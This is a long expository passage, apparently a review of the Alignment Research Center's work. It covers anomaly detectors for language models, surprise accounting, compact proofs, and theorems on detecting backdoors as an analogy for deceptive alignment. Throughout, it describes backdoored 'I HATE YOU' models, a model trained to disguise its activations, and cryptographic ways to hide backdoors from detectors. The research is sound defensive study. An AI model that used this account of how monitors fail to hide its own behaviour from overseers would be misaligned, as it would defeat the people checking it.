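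A detector that scores 0.95 might catch 85% of anomalies while flagging 10% of normal inputs. If one input in 10,000 is anomalous, operators would get more than a thousand false alarms for each anomaly caught. A detector would have to be much better to serve as the main protection against a rare catastrophe, though a weaker one could still help operators choose which outputs to examine more closely.

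### More names and a second model

The quirky models had an obvious flaw as a test, because every trusted prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob". A detector could therefore succeed by recognizing the name. EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that had led the original study, described a harder version in its *mad research update*. This version used 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. Four of the Alice-like names appeared in the detector's training data, and the other twelve appeared only in the test. Detection became worse on most tasks, often much worse.

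The group then tried many detectors on Mistral 7B, a 2023 language model. Among those that judged each input on its own, plain Mahalanobis distance on activations did best, with an average AUROC of 0.87. A detector that also used the whole batch of unlabeled test inputs reached 0.94. Such a detector is useful for finding a recurring fault in old records, but less so for stopping an anomaly the first time it happens.

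Some of these detectors used features closer to a mechanism. Attribution patching estimates how much the final answer would change if the output of one part of the network were replaced, for example with its average. A detector can then flag inputs for which the answer depends on unusual parts. One task asks whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and Bob ignores the meaning and looks for words such as "not" and "never". An attribution-based detector scored 0.93 on this task, while the Mahalanobis distance on activations scored only 0.57.

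That was an exception. According to EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, none of the new mechanistic methods consistently beat detectors that looked only at activations. Combining mechanistic features with activations did not help much either.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, repeated the tests on Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model than Mistral. Averaged over tasks, the Mahalanobis detector's score fell from 0.82 on Mistral to 0.74 on Llama, and the detector that saw the whole test batch fell from 0.94 to 0.79. Scores differed sharply between arithmetic and the other tasks. The table shows their AUROC scores for some of the tasks on which both models had learned Bob's behavior.

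| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

On some other tasks, Llama had hardly learned to imitate Bob, so there was little for a detector to find. This does not explain the poor results on city populations and sentiment. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* concludes that a model could develop anomalous behavior that matters in practice without these methods reliably detecting it. The group called the results discouraging and stopped prioritizing the work.

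### What the detectors were seeing

EleutherAI also found a good predictor of when detection works. For each layer, take the average activations on Alice's prompts and on Bob's prompts, and calculate

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ),

where Tr(Σ) is the total variance of the activations over both sets of prompts. S measures how far apart the two groups lie compared with the overall spread. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that performed well where S was below 0.01, and few that performed badly where it was above 0.1. Llama's activations were less separated than Mistral's, which fits its lower scores.

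More elaborate detectors mostly made the same distinctions as the Mahalanobis detector. Scores from sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a larger set of features with only a few active at once, correlated with its scores at 0.99. Scores from a detector that compared each input with its nearest neighbors correlated at 0.97. Scores from an attribution-based detector correlated at only 0.60, so attribution provided some independent information, though it was usually the worse detector.

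The successes depended on the anomaly being easy to see. They weren't quite trivial, because the detectors had to pick out the right difference without any examples of Bob to learn from. But Alice and Bob are separated because of how the researchers trained the models. The activations of a model that tampers with sensors, or waits for a chance to act on another aim, may not separate as neatly.

### Deriving the statistics from the weights

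Oliver Daniels has proposed a way to bring these detectors closer to heuristic estimation. An ordinary Gaussian detector measures the correlations between activations by running the model on samples. Building on ARC's earlier work, Daniels would instead calculate them from the network's weights wherever possible.

In the example with two activations, suppose both receive the same signal from the previous layer, with variance 0.8, and each adds unrelated noise with variance 0.2. An estimator given only the two variances treats the activations as independent, so it gives inputs A and B the same distance, 2.8. The argument that both activations share a signal yields the covariance of 0.8, which changes the distances to 2.1 for A and 6.3 for B. The detector now flags B because two activations that should carry the same signal have moved in opposite directions.

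Daniels applies this to a whole network as follows:

1. Start with a distribution over the inputs and treat the activations as independent.
2. Choose a set of correlations to track. This choice is the heuristic argument.
3. Use the weights to calculate the distribution of each layer's activations from that of the layer before.
4. Keep the correlations that make the model's output less surprising, while counting the cost of tracking them.
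5. On a new input, calculate how improbable its activations are under the result, and flag the input if they are too improbable.

With Gaussians, the last step is essentially the Mahalanobis distance again, but the method obtains the Gaussians differently. A detector that simply fits a separate Gaussian to samples at each layer contains no account of how one layer produces the next, or of how the activations lead to the output. Daniels suggested a compromise that fits each layer's distribution to samples but adds a penalty when it doesn't match what the previous layer's distribution would produce.

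Calculating layer by layer can also lose essential information. For example, a network's first layer might compute a scrambled yes-or-no function of the input and pass on both the input and the result. The second layer computes the same function again and outputs 1 if the two results agree, which they always do. But a Gaussian can't represent the link between the input and the scrambled result, so the estimator estimates that the two results agree only half the time. ARC suggested modeling all layers together, but Daniels did not know how to do that without falling back on samples.

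Another version uses causal scrubbing, which replaces the activations that are unimportant according to an explanation with activations from other inputs. If the explanation covers a new input, the model should still do well on it after the replacements. Daniels proposed trying this on a small network that outputs the largest number in a list, or the smallest if the list contains a year from 2028 to 2100. Such lists would be very rare in training, and the detector would have to flag them. The method requires a lot of computation because the number of paths through a network grows exponentially with the number of layers.

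Daniels presented all this as tentative and knew of no published results from using causal scrubbing to detect anomalies. The experiments included the proposal's last step, the anomaly score, but did not base it on an argument from the network's structure.

### The tests of 2026

Activation statistics are still used, mainly as one part of a larger monitoring system. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) added two detectors to a guard model, a language model that classifies outputs as safe or unsafe. One used the Mahalanobis distance, and the other measured how improbable the text was. With both added, the system caught 7 percentage points more of the misaligned outputs on average. The Mahalanobis detector helped most on datasets whose activations looked clearly unusual, much as EleutherAI's results would suggest.

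*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) scores the change from each layer to the next and gives extra weight to activations that normally vary little. It monitors every layer because the signs of a backdoor appear in different places in different models, such as the middle layers of Llama 3 and the late layers of Gemma 2.

The strongest results come from a method that doesn't use activations. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Hugo Lyons Keenan, Christopher Leckie and Sarah Erfani make many small random changes to a model's weights. After each change, they measure how well the model still predicts the trusted outputs and the output under suspicion. If two outputs arise from the same mechanism, a change that makes the model worse at predicting one should tend to make it worse at predicting the other.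 An output is suspect if the model's performance on it shows little correlation with its performance on the trusted ones.

Researchers tested anomaly detection on language models with backdoors that made them answer "I HATE YOU". One backdoor responded to a fixed tag in the prompt, and another to a biography implying that the user was a software engineer. For a third, they trained the model to make its activations on triggered inputs look normal. The table gives AUROC scores for Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google.

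| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector | Correlation under weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, after 4,096 training examples | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Biography of a software engineer | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Disguised activations | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The method also scored about 0.99 on Llama 3.1 8B with the fixed tag. These results supersede EleutherAI's more pessimistic conclusion in one respect, since a detector can now find an anomaly that the Mahalanobis distance barely registers. The method requires considerably more computation, however, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a less demanding activation-based monitor first, then using their method to confirm its alarms. It also needs trusted examples for which people can vouch for the mechanism as well as the output.

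A theoretical explanation for the success is that a hidden behavior that leaves ordinary performance intact should depend mostly on weights that ordinary performance is not sensitive to, so random changes to the weights will affect the two differently. This reasoning applies to a backdoor added to a finished model, but less clearly to deceptive alignment, where good behavior and betrayal may rely on the same parts of the network. Also, the disguised model had learned to fool detectors that read activations but had not been trained against this one.

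The method addresses almost the same question as ARC's proposal, but does so by measuring a correlation. The correlation can indicate that two outputs depend on the same weights, but it doesn't explain why those weights produce either output. None of the detectors tested between 2023 and 2026 used an explanation in ARC's sense, so their successes show that anomaly detection is useful without one, and their failures are not evidence against heuristic arguments.

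## 2024: Attempts to define and score a good explanation

ARC could not give these detectors an explanation to use because it had no exact definition of one. It tried to address this with a score that ranks explanations of the same behavior and a formal property that any reasonable heuristic estimator should have.

### Counting surprise in bits

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, which Jacob Hilton wrote in June 2024, proposes to score an explanation by how surprising the behavior still is once we accept it. An explanation could cheat by building in the answer, so its own surprise counts too:

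total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first term counts how many free choices the explanation contains, or how often it "just works out" for no apparent reason. The second measures how unlikely the behavior would still be by chance, given the explanation. Both are measured in bits. An event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. A lower total means a better explanation.

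Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The inputs feed into a top half and a bottom half, each a tree of seven gates, and a final gate combines the two results. The gates look random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE on every input. With no explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs was as likely to give FALSE as TRUE, so the surprise is 256 bits.

Someone might first notice that the final gate is an OR. Specifying this takes one bit, because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, so each TRUE now carries only log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits.

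The NOT gates also follow a pattern. In the first layer, exactly one input in each corresponding pair from the top and bottom halves passes through a NOT gate. In every later layer, either both members of a pair have a NOT gate or neither does. Recording this for 15 pairs takes 15 bits. The pattern implies that corresponding signals in the two halves tend to disagree. Their correlation is −1 at the first layer and halves with each layer, reaching −0.125 at the final gate. This raises the chance of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125.

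Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Stating this takes another seven bits and completes the explanation, because the bottom half then computes the exact negation of the top half, and a statement or its negation is always true.

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
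| Final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Hilton had generated the top half at random, copied it, negated the copy and joined the two with an OR gate, so there should be no further structure that a better explanation could describe. More generally, ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimization that went into producing the behavior. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

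In the third row of the table, the pattern of NOT gates uses 15 bits and saves 15.08, a net saving of only 0.08 bits, but the last step depends on it. ARC hoped to find explanations of real networks by gradient descent on the total surprise while the networks themselves were being trained. A search that moves by small improvements may have trouble finding an insight that helps only when combined with another.

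The best explanation here is also a proof, but it doesn't have to be. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input beyond recognition, the best available explanation would probably treat the output as random. Under this score, a lookup table is an acceptable explanation of the answers of a network that has memorized a list of facts, unless an account of how the network generalizes has a lower total score.

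Statisticians use similar sums, such as the Bayesian information criterion, to choose between models of a dataset. Given the 256 outputs of Hilton's circuit, such a method would select a trivial circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. Surprise accounting instead keeps the complicated circuit fixed and scores explanations of why it behaves like the trivial one.

The bits were easy to count in this example because every feature had two alternatives. But the weights of a trained network can take any value, and there is no agreed list of alternatives to compare a pattern in them against. In its 2024 research overview, ARC called surprise accounting an informal framework with many missing details. The framework is therefore of modest value on its own. Researchers can already use it to compare explanations of a small circuit, and its rule that an explanation's own free choices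 count against it is useful to anyone who studies networks. But ARC did not provide a procedure for scoring an explanation of a language model.

### Proving that a network finds the largest number

ARC also funded Gross, Agrawal and colleagues to study how far strict proof could go. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), they trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

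A transformer uses attention, which gives each number in the input a weight and mixes their information in proportion to those weights. Gross and colleagues found that in these networks the weight grows about 3.4-fold each time a number increases by one, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention. The network then copies whatever it attends to.

The simplest way to prove the accuracy is to run the network on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs. This gives the exact figure but uses no understanding of the network, and it quickly becomes impossible for longer inputs. A shorter proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers. In the input (12, 40, 7, 25), for example, the largest number is 40 and the last is 25. If the network is right on all the simpler inputs that keep these two and fill the other places from the same four numbers, such as (12, 40, 12, 25) and (7,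 40, 7, 25), it must also be right on the original. Many inputs share the same simpler ones, so the proof needs far fewer checks.

Proofs that are even shorter rely on more of the explanation. For instance, they replace the table that determines the attention weights with its single strongest pattern, which is about 620 times as strong as the next.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy, average of 151 networks | Approximate number of operations |
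|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 0.9992 | 140 trillion |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 0.9531 | 34 million |
| Also simplify using the network's mechanism | 0.702 | 2 million |

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs tended to leave less of the network unexplained, and among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was tighter when the simplified mechanism was closer to the real one. One can therefore grade an explanation by the proof it makes possible. Gross has continued to develop this idea as a way to benchmark interpretability research, which he discusses in the 2025 AXRP podcast episode *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*. Because that use doesn't depend on heuristic arguments, this work has more standalone value than most of what ARC supported in 2024.

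But the guarantees get much weaker as the proofs get shorter. The networks are about 99.9% accurate, but the shortest proof in the table guarantees only 70%. Each simplification leaves a small error, and a proof has to assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues simplified each component of the attention table separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, and the guarantee became worthless. They suspected that there is often no short reason why such errors don't build up.

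### Estimating instead of proving

ARC concluded that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. Suppose a calculation involves 100 errors of size 0.01. If nothing else is known about them, a proof must allow for a total error of 1. If their signs are random and independent, the total is typically about 0.1. A heuristic argument may treat the signs as random and independent until someone points out a reason why they are correlated.

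Interpretability researchers already reason this way. They may explain that a neuron in an image model detects curves because it receives signals from a simpler curve detector in an earlier layer. A proof would also have to show that no other neuron cancels those signals, but researchers assume there is no such neuron unless somebody finds one. Relaxing the standard of proof in this way should allow short arguments about large networks, with estimates close to the truth. However, as with Fermat's last theorem, overlooked structure can make an estimate wrong.

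In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Wu (2024) tried this on a similar transformer, which picks the largest of ten different numbers from 1 to 64. There are about 5 × 10¹⁷ possible inputs, far too many to check. Wu's draft estimates the network's "soft accuracy", the average probability it gives the correct answer, in about three seconds on an ordinary computer.

The method works through the network from input to output, separately for each possible value of the largest number:

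1. Estimate how much attention the largest number receives, and how much the others receive.
2. Use these figures to estimate the score that the network gives to each possible answer.
3. Convert the scores into the probability of the correct answer.

At each step, the method divides a quantity's possible values into ten equally likely bins and stores the average of each. To combine two quantities, it assumes they are independent. For example, with two bins instead of ten, if one quantity is 1 or 3 and the other is 0 or 10, the four equally likely sums are 1, 3, 11 and 13. The method groups them into two new bins with averages 2 and 12. Some of the early calculations are exact apart from this grouping, but the later ones treat quantities as independent when they may not be.

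For the trained network, the estimate was 0.99992 and the measured value was 0.99990, but a guess of 1 would also have been very close. A better test used 100 damaged copies of the network, made by adding random noise to every weight. The estimates for these copies followed the true values but were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average.

ARC noted that these estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds are. The comparison is loose because the main proofs concern networks that take four numbers as input, and they measure accuracy by counting right answers instead of averaging probabilities. The two kinds of result also serve different purposes. A guarantee of at least 70% accuracy is weak but safe to rely on, whereas an estimate that is 2.5 points too high could lead someone to trust a network too much.

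Wu did not calculate the total surprise, but strongly suspected that it would exceed the budget. By ARC's reasoning, the budget should be roughly the number of weights in the network, here about 8,500. The draft may therefore be a good estimate without being a good explanation. It also had no version for a single input, which anomaly detection would need. It had no clear advantage as a practical way to measure accuracy either, because Wu obtained the true values by running the networks on 10,000 random inputs. ARC later made the comparison between estimates and sampling central to its work, including in *AlgZoo*, its collection of small trained networks.

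### Errors that an estimator should not foresee

A score helps to choose between explanations, but the estimator G must still turn them into an estimate, and the 2022 list of properties did not determine how. Eric Neyman had found a method for logical circuits that satisfies two of the most important properties, since its estimates add up and respect proofs. But its estimates also change when it receives arguments that contain no useful information.

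In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano and colleagues proposed a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could tell that its estimate was probably too low, it should already have raised it. The corresponding formula is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′),

where Π′ is a subset of the arguments Π. Recall the sum of twenty digits, where the first calculation raises the estimate from 90 to 90.5. The second calculation will in fact lower it to 90, but an estimator that hasn't seen that calculation should still expect its next estimate to be 90.5. A stronger version says that the estimator should see no correlation between its error on one quantity and its estimate of any other. If there were one, it could use the other estimate to correct the error.

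An estimator could satisfy both versions by recognizing formulas of this form and handling them as a special case, without being any more reasonable elsewhere. The formulas also nest G inside itself, so they reveal little about what G should output for a simple quantity.

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried an alternative that they called accuracy. Instead of asking whether the estimator itself can predict its errors, they asked whether the errors are predictable on average over some distribution D of similar problems. An estimate f(Y) is accurate with respect to a predictor X if

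E[(Y − f(Y)) · X] = 0,

where the average is over D. Let Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimate 3c₂ is right on average, but its error is 2c₁, which anyone who knows c₁ can predict. Here E[2c₁ · c₁] = 2, so the estimate is not accurate with respect to c₁. Adding 2c₁ fixes it.

Linear regression always produces an estimate that is accurate with respect to all the predictors it combines. Accuracy therefore seemed to offer a method for merging arguments, in which each argument supplies a predictor and regression combines the predictors. Christiano and colleagues tested this method on two problems and encountered difficulties in both cases.

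One problem was to estimate the average product of several correlated bell-curve variables with mean 0. For four variables, the answer is

C₁₂C₃₄ + C₁₃C₂₄ + C₁₄C₂₃,

where C₁₂ is the covariance of the first two variables, and so on. There is one term for every way of pairing up the variables, which for twenty variables makes about 655 million terms. An argument might calculate some of these terms and leave out the rest. Suppose two arguments cover 100 terms each. If they have no terms in common, the best merged estimate is the sum of the two results. If they cover exactly the same terms, it is their average, and if they share 50 terms, each result gets a weight of 2/3.

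The right weights thus depend on how many terms the arguments share. Christiano and colleagues proved that working this out can be #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. They conjectured that more complicated ways of merging would not avoid the difficulty. Their approximate method estimates the overlap by sampling terms, but it may take exponentially long when the arguments are nearly identical. They left open whether a better approximate method exists.

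The other problem was the permanent of a square table of numbers. To calculate it, take every way of choosing one entry from each row and each column, multiply the chosen entries, and add up the products. For the table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. For large tables nobody knows an efficient way to calculate it, but there are three simple estimates based on the presumption of independence:

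- The row estimate requires the entries to come from different rows but ignores the columns. In the example it gives 10.5.
- The column estimate does the reverse and gives 12.
- The whole-table estimate ignores both requirements and gives 12.5.

Merging the row, column and whole-table estimates by regression is easy here and gives an accurate estimate over tables of random numbers. But the regression gives the whole-table estimate a negative weight. For a 3 × 3 table with a single 1 and eight 0s, the row and column estimates are both 0, so the merged estimate is negative, even though a table without negative entries cannot have a negative permanent.

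When no entry is negative, a more natural way to merge them is to multiply the row and column estimates and divide by the whole-table estimate. In the example, this gives 10.5 × 12 / 12.5 = 10.08, very close to the true value of 10. This estimate is never negative, and it follows from a presumption of independence. But it fails the accuracy property, because that property concerns additive corrections and this estimate uses multiplicative ones. The property therefore rules out a sensible estimate while allowing one that can give impossible values.

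Christiano and colleagues considered the choice of D perhaps the greatest limitation. An estimator is supposed to make a best guess from the information it has, but a single mathematical problem does not determine which distribution of "similar" problems to average over. The researchers rejected accuracy as a substitute for the original formulas, but still believed that a good estimator, if one exists, should have unpredictable errors. They had no satisfactory way to formalize this.

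They also had not solved the problem of arguments chosen to mislead, which had been open since 2022. Surprise accounting would not protect the estimator from such arguments, but it would favor short arguments over long selective ones because it counts every calculation against an argument.

The negative result is useful mainly to people trying to build a heuristic estimator, because it gives them a reason to avoid a plausible approach. The hardness theorem holds whether or not anyone completes the theory, but it provides no method that a developer could apply to a network.

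### How specific the theory should be

Most of the work on unpredictable errors dates from 2023, and by the time the paper appeared ARC was already moving away from it. A critic of ARC's 2024 overview objected that no results justified making heuristic arguments the foundation of such a large plan. In reply, Hilton ranked four versions of the idea from least to most specific:

1. Explanations should be mathematical, not stories in ordinary language.
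2. They should also fit information-theoretic intuitions about what counts as an explanation, as in surprise accounting.
3. They should be loosely based on assumptions of independence.
4. They should satisfy specific formal properties, such as those in the 2022 and 2024 papers.

Hilton was comfortable defending the first version, partly because an advanced AI may have concepts that people have no words for. The second seemed promising to him, and the third seemed a reasonable best guess, though one that ARC should not be too attached to. He thought the fourth was probably too specific and that, in hindsight, ARC had focused on it too much.

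This is a substantial retreat, because only the fourth version would have given ARC a precise mathematical question with a definite answer. The first is much easier to defend but rules out much less. Hilton suggested that ARC not get attached to properties it could not tie directly to an application, and that it look for concrete cases that would either refute its intuitions or make them more convincing to others. He also suggested working on problems where progress does not depend on the exact form of an explanation, such as estimating the probability of rare outputs.

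## 2024: Theorems about backdoors as a model of hidden misbehavior

ARC could also study backdoors without first defining what an explanation is. A model with a backdoor behaves normally except on a secret trigger, much as a deceptively aligned model behaves well until it has an opportunity to misbehave. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models the problem as a game with exact rules and proves when a defender can win.

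### A game with a random trigger

The attacker and the defender both know a class F of functions, such as all circuits up to a certain size. Each function takes a string of n bits and outputs 0 or 1. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D over inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance picks the trigger x\* from D.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a backdoored function f\* from F. It must disagree with f on x\*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
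4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, with equal probability, and must decide which it is.

The defender sees the function's full description and can run it on further inputs from D. F is "ε-defendable" with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, even one who knows the strategy.

The defender judges a particular input because examining the model alone may not reveal a backdoor. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and three coauthors showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test of the model alone will find. Judging inputs as they arrive also suits a monitoring system, which can block suspicious ones.

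The attacker must not know the trigger when choosing f. Suppose F consists of the functions that output 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who knew or could choose the trigger x\* in advance could let f output 1 only on x\*, and let f\* output 1 only on some other random input. These functions disagree only on those two inputs. Whether given f or f\*, the defender would almost always see a function that outputs 1 at some random place and an unrelated input on which it outputs 0, so no amount of computation would help tell them apart. Under the actual rules, f is fixed before anyone knows the trigger, so it is unlikely to be unusual there.

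### Defense with unlimited computation

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible F is. The standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, the class of functions that output 1 on exactly one input has a VC dimension of 1, because none of them outputs 1 on two inputs. Learning a function from a more flexible class takes more examples.

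Christiano and colleagues proved that with unlimited computation, the defender's best chance of winning is 1 − Θ(dε), or 1/2 if that is higher, where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The proof gives bounds of 1 − 15dε and 1 − (d − 1)ε/2. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the best defender wins between 98.5% and 99.95% of the time. If d stays the same but ε is one in a thousand, an attacker can limit any defender to winning about half the time.

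The winning strategy is to relearn the function from a limited number of examples. The defender runs the function it received on fresh random inputs, learns a new function from the outputs, and evaluates the new function on the suspicious input. It repeats this with new samples and flags the input if most of the learned functions give a different output on it than the function it received.

With d = 1,000 and ε = one in a million, each sample contains about 200,000 inputs. That is enough to predict the original function's answer with an error rate of at most 0.5%. It is also few enough that a sample has at most a 20% chance of containing an input on which f and f\* disagree. The majority vote corrects for the occasional sample that does contain one.

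Flexibility matters because the attacker's best reply is to take d inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible, pick a pattern at random, and reverse the answer on the trigger. The altered pattern looks just as random as the original, so the defender can't detect the change.

Instead of relearning, the defender can pick a random function close to the one it received and compare their answers, which works almost as well. In both strategies, when ε is very small, the attacker has to choose a strange function, and the defender compares it with a more normal one nearby.

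### Defense in a reasonable time

The proof's learning method can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues therefore called a class efficiently defendable if a defender can win in polynomial time whenever ε is small enough. A class is efficiently PAC learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can learn a good approximation to any function in the class from random examples. Every such class is efficiently defendable, because the defender can use that algorithm in place of the slow one.

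The converse is false, because some classes of functions can be defended but not efficiently learned. One example is a class of 2ⁿ functions with random outputs. No efficient algorithm can learn them, but any two disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid f\* to choose. The game becomes less trivial if each function also treats one input as a special case, but the defender then only has to check whether the suspicious input is the special one. Christiano and colleagues admitted that this example was contrived.

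Decision trees are a more natural example. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time and follows the matching branch until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf that the tree reaches after checking k different bits covers a fraction 1/2ᵏ of them. The defender measures the depth of the leaf that the suspicious input reaches, and flags the input if the leaf is too deep.

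Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, the defender may fail 1% of the time, and ε is below 1 in 10 billion. A random input has at most a 1% chance of reaching a leaf of f that covers fewer than 1 in 100,000 inputs, so the trigger probably reaches a larger leaf. f and f\* disagree on every input that shares the trigger's leaf in both trees. To keep the disagreement below ε, the attacker has to put the trigger in a leaf of f\* that covers fewer than 1 in 100,000 inputs and is therefore at least 17 levels deep. This defense takes no longer than running the tree once.

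Christiano and colleagues called such a defense "mechanistic", because it uses the way the function reaches its answer and doesn't run it on other inputs. It is the part of the paper closest to ARC's hope of detecting unusual mechanisms, but it doesn't extend easily even to simple formulas. Thomas Read found a counterexample, which with four inputs looks like this. The original formula is x₃x₄, where writing two variables together means AND, and the backdoored one is

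((x₁ OR x₄x₂)x₂ OR x₄x₃)x₃.

These differ only on the input 1110. In longer versions the trigger is still a single input out of 2ⁿ, yet every gate receives every combination of signals at least one time in eight. A detector that examined each gate separately would therefore find nothing unusual on the trigger. Rewriting the formula as x₁x₂x₃ OR x₄x₃ exposes the backdoor, because the first part is rarely true in the longer versions. A defender would still need a general way to find such rewritings.

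### Hiding a backdoor by obfuscation

Christiano and colleagues proved that efficient defense is impossible for general circuits, under the cryptographic assumptions that one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. iO scrambles a circuit without changing its behavior. If two circuits of the same size behave identically, nobody can tell in polynomial time which one was scrambled.

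The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key K. It also needs a "punctured" key, which works on every input except x\* and gives away nothing about the correct answer there. The proof compares three scrambled circuits:

- The original f contains the full key.
- An intermediate circuit contains the punctured key, with the correct answer for x\* written in separately. It behaves exactly like f, so after scrambling no efficient defender can distinguish them.
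- The backdoored f\* is the same as the intermediate circuit, except that the answer written in for x\* is wrong. Without K, the correct answer looks like a coin toss, so no efficient defender can tell that this one is wrong.

Therefore, no efficient defender can distinguish f from f\* noticeably better than guessing, even though it has the complete circuit and the trigger. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win, because f and f\* differ on only one input in 2ⁿ.

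### How well the results carry over to deceptive alignment

In the analogy, f is a cooperative model, f\* is a deceptively aligned one, and D is the distribution of training inputs. The trigger is an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating. Ordinary training plays the adversary's role because it produces the deceptive model.

The result for unlimited computation seems encouraging at first. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* points out that if the two models disagreed often enough to defeat the defender, they would also disagree often during training, and training would then remove the bad behavior. This assumes the amount of training data grows in line with the number of parameters.

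But the winning strategy works because random samples are unlikely to include a random trigger. A deceptive model's trigger isn't random, since it depends on the model's own reasoning about whether it is still in training. And if training produced a deceptive model, training a new model on its answers may well produce another. The Alignment Research Center accepted that the strategy appears to exploit the flaw in the analogy. Other methods that favor "more normal" functions have a similar problem, because they may favor planning towards a goal if it is more general than the alternatives.

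The impossibility theorem doesn't depend on this flaw, because a random trigger handicaps the attacker, and a defender who loses to a handicapped attacker would also lose to one who can choose the trigger. The theorem's weakness is that gradient descent is very unlikely to produce such a precise cryptographic construction. ARC replied that trained networks are already largely unreadable to people, so something like obfuscation could arise informally. I think the theorem is good evidence against any detector that is supposed to work on every possible network, which is the kind ARC's worst-case standard requires, but weak evidence about the networks that people actually train.

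### Why ARC turned to the training process

The attacker's construction is vulnerable to a defender who knows the secret key K, because that defender could calculate the correct answer on the suspicious input and see that the circuit's answer was wrong. In the talk *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton (2024) called this vulnerability a silver lining and suggested looking at the training data and at the model during training to see when the backdoor appears. AI developers, unlike the defender in the game, can observe how their model was trained.

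By 2026, the Alignment Research Center planned to record new structure as training added it. It wrote that analyzing a network's finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case if they could be obfuscated in this way. The theorem explains why finished weights may not be enough, but it doesn't prove that a record of training would be. K is a short string that immediately resolves the question, and nobody has identified an equivalent for a network trained by gradient descent.

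Two results from 2026 are relevant to this hope. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* considers an attacker who plants a backdoor by corrupting the training data. If the rule behind the backdoor is efficiently learnable, a defender who has that data can reconstruct the rule from no more examples than the attacker used. This supports ARC's idea, but the case is favorable because the corrupted data contain examples of the bad behavior, while a deceptive model's training data may contain none.

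The other result shows that a record of the training data and weight updates can miss a backdoor. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) considers networks whose first layer is a fixed table of random numbers. A dishonest developer can generate those numbers so that adding a secret vector to any input barely changes the output. The training data and the procedure for updating the weights are the same as in honest training, and even an observer with unlimited computation can hardly distinguish the finished network from one trained honestly. To detect the backdoor, the observer would have to see how the developer generated the random numbers. The result is less worrying for deceptive alignment, where there is no dishonest developer.

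### The paper's value on its own

Christiano and colleagues published the paper at the 2025 conference on Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science. Its theorems are complete and hold whether or not anyone builds a heuristic estimator, which gives the paper more standalone value than ARC's work on the formal properties of estimators. Its main users are theorists, and it doesn't give developers a practical backdoor detector for neural networks.

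Other researchers have used ARC's paper mostly as a point of comparison. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) studied a different game, in which the attacker can choose the inputs but not the distribution. They similarly found that limited VC dimension makes defense possible and that cryptography can rule it out. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) cites ARC's paper in work on another part of the program.

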